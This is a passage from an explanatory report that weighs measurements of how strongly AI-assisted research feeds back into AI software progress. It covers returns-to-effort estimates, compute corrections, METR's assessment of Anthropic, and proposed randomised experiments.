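This conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If good training data became harder to create as software improved, so that progress slowed in proportion to S^0.3, this would have the same effect as adding 0.3 to β. An explosion with λn − β = 0.2 would then become a slowdown. Davidson offers no measurement that rules this out. But he notes that data in many areas is already close to the best human experts can supply, so if software progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

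Forethought concedes to sceptics that a lack of data may significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on coding but little that demonstrates skills such as research taste. Davidson also accepts that algorithms that work best at large scale could "very plausibly block" an explosion, although he counts this as a shortage of compute.

The remaining dispute is about how AI would learn the rest of the economy's work. Davidson expects an explosion to produce a learning method at least as efficient as a human's, and he argues that learning methods transfer well between subjects even when trained skills don't. The transformer, for instance, began as a way of processing text and now also handles images and sound. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Reed doubts that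 a laboratory could identify the best learning method without testing candidates on a variety of real problems. Even if he is right, software for AI research could keep improving while a lack of data held back AI's other abilities.

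## What measurements say about the strength of the feedback

An explosion can still happen after one factor stops improving, but only if the remaining feedback, λn, exceeds β. Researchers have estimated parts of this condition from the history of chess engines, language models and other software, and METR has measured the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Nearly all of this evidence comes from years when compute was growing.

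### What researchers would have to measure

To learn how much a factor matters, one would change it and hold the others fixed. For example, a laboratory might double its number of researchers without buying more chips and see how much faster its software improved. Such comparisons are rare because laboratories hired staff and bought chips at the same time.

History can provide an estimate of r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly make up for the rising difficulty of finding improvements. In the Jones equation, this means that

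r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Suppose a laboratory's staff and compute both triple every year while its software improves 5.2-fold. The continuously compounded growth rates are 1.10 for effort and 1.65 for software, so r is 1.5. Effort triples whether labour or compute contributes more to it, so we can't tell from these data how much each contributes. Their shares matter once the laboratory stops adding chips, because in a Cobb-Douglas function, fixing compute multiplies r by the exponent on labour. An exponent of 0.9 lowers r to 1.35, which is still enough for an explosion, but an exponent of 0.5 lowers it to 0.75, and progress slows.

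Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating the exponents from laboratories' budgets. If another dollar spent on chips bought more progress than another dollar spent on staff, a laboratory would move money to chips until the gains were equal. An input's share of spending would then equal the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more of that input. This works only if laboratories know what their inputs are worth. It also describes only their present mix of labour and compute, which would soon change greatly in an explosion on fixed chips. The method can't be applied to research taste, because taste has no market price or agreed unit.

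### Returns to research effort by field

Epoch AI has its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
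|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | Authors of relevant papers | Median above 1, not statistically significant |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of relevant papers | Median above 1, not statistically significant |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors of relevant papers | Median above 1, not statistically significant |
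| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Authors of relevant papers | Median above 1, not statistically significant |

The standard error for Stockfish implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so r could be on either side of the threshold. For the other four fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, or one data point per field. For two of those fields, the data also measure the wrong kind of progress for modeling a growing population of AI researchers. The computer-vision data track the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning data track how much practice a system needs.

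Returns in software look higher than in the economy as a whole. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated their analysis. But none of these studies held compute fixed. The tests in the Stockfish data need computing power, so that estimate can't separate the effect of the developers' ideas from the effect of the computing power used to test them.

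Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models in two ways. When they counted published papers, their central estimate of r was above 1 and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty was again large. They then measured effort using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of 0.85 a year, compute at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1. With an exponent of 0.67 on compute, research effort grew at 1.15 a year, so r was about 0.96.

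### The correction for fixed compute

The r of 0.96 applies to a laboratory in which both inputs grow. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59–75% of research spending. At their central figure of 67%, correcting for fixed compute cuts r from 0.96 to 0.32. Across the whole range, the corrected r is between 0.23 and 0.40. At the central share, an explosion would be possible only if r were above 3 before the correction.

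The corrected estimate comes closest to describing fixed compute, but the correction is calculated from the Cobb-Douglas function rather than observed. If labour and experiments are poorer substitutes than that function assumes, even an r well above 3 might not be enough. If better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow and r needs no correction. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which is true from changes in prices, but the two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers.

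### Errors in the measures of input and output

Counts of research effort miss ideas from outside the field or laboratory being counted. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. A count of one laboratory's staff and chips also leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than those of AI companies. Including them would therefore lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r.

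The measures of output may be worse. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis of benchmark scores casts doubt on this assumption. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures of capability at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

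If growth is speeding up, research effort is more than making up for the rising difficulty, and the ratio of growth rates understates r. But AI systems now do some of the research, and estimates that leave this labour out of the input understate the growth of effort and overstate r. Recent acceleration is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work AI did. Estimates of r may also be too high because they count gains from larger training runs as gains from research.

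### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

The calculation uses r = 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term comes from comparing the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. One per cent more compute adds about 0.065 points, so the term is 6.5, and doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. The calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

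An extra ECI point requires algorithms to become roughly 15% more efficient. With r at 1, a laboratory then needs about 15% more research effort to keep up its pace. The loop can keep accelerating only if each extra point raises research effort by more than that.

There is almost no direct evidence of how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so as a rough estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

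The 9% is probably too high. Staff may overstate their own gains, and faster staff don't speed up the part of research that depends on compute. If labour has an exponent of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The feedback would then have to be about five times stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the same quantity from spending. An ECI point appears to be worth about 15–30% more compute for running AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on such compute gives the rise in research effort. Even at 30%, the share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. No laboratory has published this share. The 15–30% range is also uncertain because it combines two older studies that used different tasks and models.

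The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The table uses estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, and assumes in every row that research effort tripled each year.

| Improvement in algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
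| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software, a later estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, even the present 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may have grown faster than the table assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

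Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period that began when AI barely helped, so the latest ECI points may have added more than that. They also report that Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. In a July note about an earlier version of the paper, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

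The condition assumes that training compute and other outside inputs are fixed, but the measurements come from years when they were growing. If the threshold were crossed, progress could accelerate for a time without more chips, though the acceleration might still end as a shortage of experiments made each further gain in capability less valuable.

### Sceptical estimates

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the calibration, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger, but allowing for labour's share of research raises that figure close to the bottom of Naam's range.

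Naam's main evidence about real research comes from OpenAI's records of its own tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They reached an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the year so far. A rule of thumb based on ECI scores predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol would reach the same success rate on four-hour coding tasks, which are about 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for this to explain.

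These records are good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because an AI system that needs regular help can still save researchers a lot of time. They also come from a company that was adding chips, so they can't show what its research would have achieved with a fixed number of chips.

According to Noahpinion's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

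That conclusion means β is above 0, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Forethought's median case, β is 0.25 and progress still accelerates. Rising costs are also hard to interpret if one measures progress on a scale like the ECI. Each point on it requires the same percentage increase in training compute, so costs can rise steeply even when research is as productive as before. Research budgets also cover chips as well as people, so their growth shows what progress cost while compute was expanding. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could do better or worse.

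### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives the strongest evidence that the feedback is already large. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces its list of the data it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute
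- spending on AI agents
- staff numbers and surveys
- about 15 interviews

The main result is that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. The 1.9 figure depends partly on models the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could still believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. This may be one reason Naam saw no sign of an acceleration.

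METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The statistical interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. Infobae notes METR's concern that progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

METR had Anthropic's compute figures for each area of training, so it could check whether compute had begun to grow faster when benchmark scores did. This let it rule out training compute as the cause of the faster growth in scores. Outsiders can't repeat the check without those figures.

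METR was much less sure what did explain the acceleration. Its figure of "perhaps ≈80%" for AI's share, which Noahpinion quotes, is explicitly a guess. If it is right, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic has likewise attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

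The 80% figure also leaves open whether better software alone produced the gain. METR's finding concerns training compute, but AI agents use other compute to do their work. If Anthropic gave its agents far more chips, as OpenAI did with its coding models, some of AI's contribution came from hardware. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

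The study leaves open how fast scores would rise if training compute stopped growing, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software efficiency originally tripled each year, and both affect benchmark scores equally. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at the same rate, software has to improve about three times as fast as before. If training compute then stopped growing and software kept up its new pace, scores would still rise about 1.3 times as fast as they did originally. But software might not keep up that pace, since the researchers and AI agents who achieved it had a growing supply of chips.

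METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The forecast is about a company that can buy more chips. METR also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in its conclusion.

Self-reports suggest that the feedback may be strengthening. The twelvefold speed-up in METR's staff polls was twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the September calibration's method, a doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart, or less than 1.5 points apart if labour has an exponent of only one third. However, the polls are weak evidence, and the calibration uses a different index from Anthropic's.

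Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about parts of the assessment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He defended the company's redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

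### Experiments with randomised compute budgets

Giving researchers random compute budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose, could avoid much of this uncertainty. In an ordinary laboratory, the best researchers may get the largest budgets, and random assignment would remove that link.

Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well. One group of teams could work with the usual labour and compute, a second could get ten times the labour, a third ten times the compute, and a fourth ten times both. Suppose research effort follows a CES function with equal weights and progress is proportional to effort. At ρ = 0, ten times either input makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and ten times both makes it 10 times as fast, which is the product of the separate gains (3.2 × 3.2). At ρ = −0.4, ten times either input makes progress only 2.4 times as fast, but ten times both still makes it 10 times as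 fast. If the combined gain is larger than the product of the separate gains, the inputs are complements and fixed compute caps research effort.

The experimenters would have to increase the inputs by a large factor. If they only doubled them, the product of the separate gains would be 2 at ρ = 0 and 1.95 at ρ = −0.2, and ordinary variation between teams would hide the difference. With tenfold increases, the products would be 10 and 7.7. Few laboratories could give a team ten times its usual staff, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which would be cheaper and closer to the situation in an explosion.

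Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be informed guesses, and twofold changes are too small to reveal much about ρ.

Running such trials is difficult even when compute isn't involved. In early 2025, a randomised trial by METR, which later studied Anthropic, found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also couldn't reliably report how long each task took. METR believed AI was by then speeding developers up more than in the first trial, but considered its new data only very weak evidence of how much.

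An experiment on compute that lasted only a few weeks would also probably understate how well labour and compute can replace each other in the long run. Small training runs can't show whether the resulting algorithms work at the frontier, which Ho and Whitfill would test separately.

They also want experiments that vary algorithms and training data independently, to find out how much of past progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would consider an explosion less likely. Statistical studies of existing models can't reliably separate the two effects, because developers usually changed both at once.
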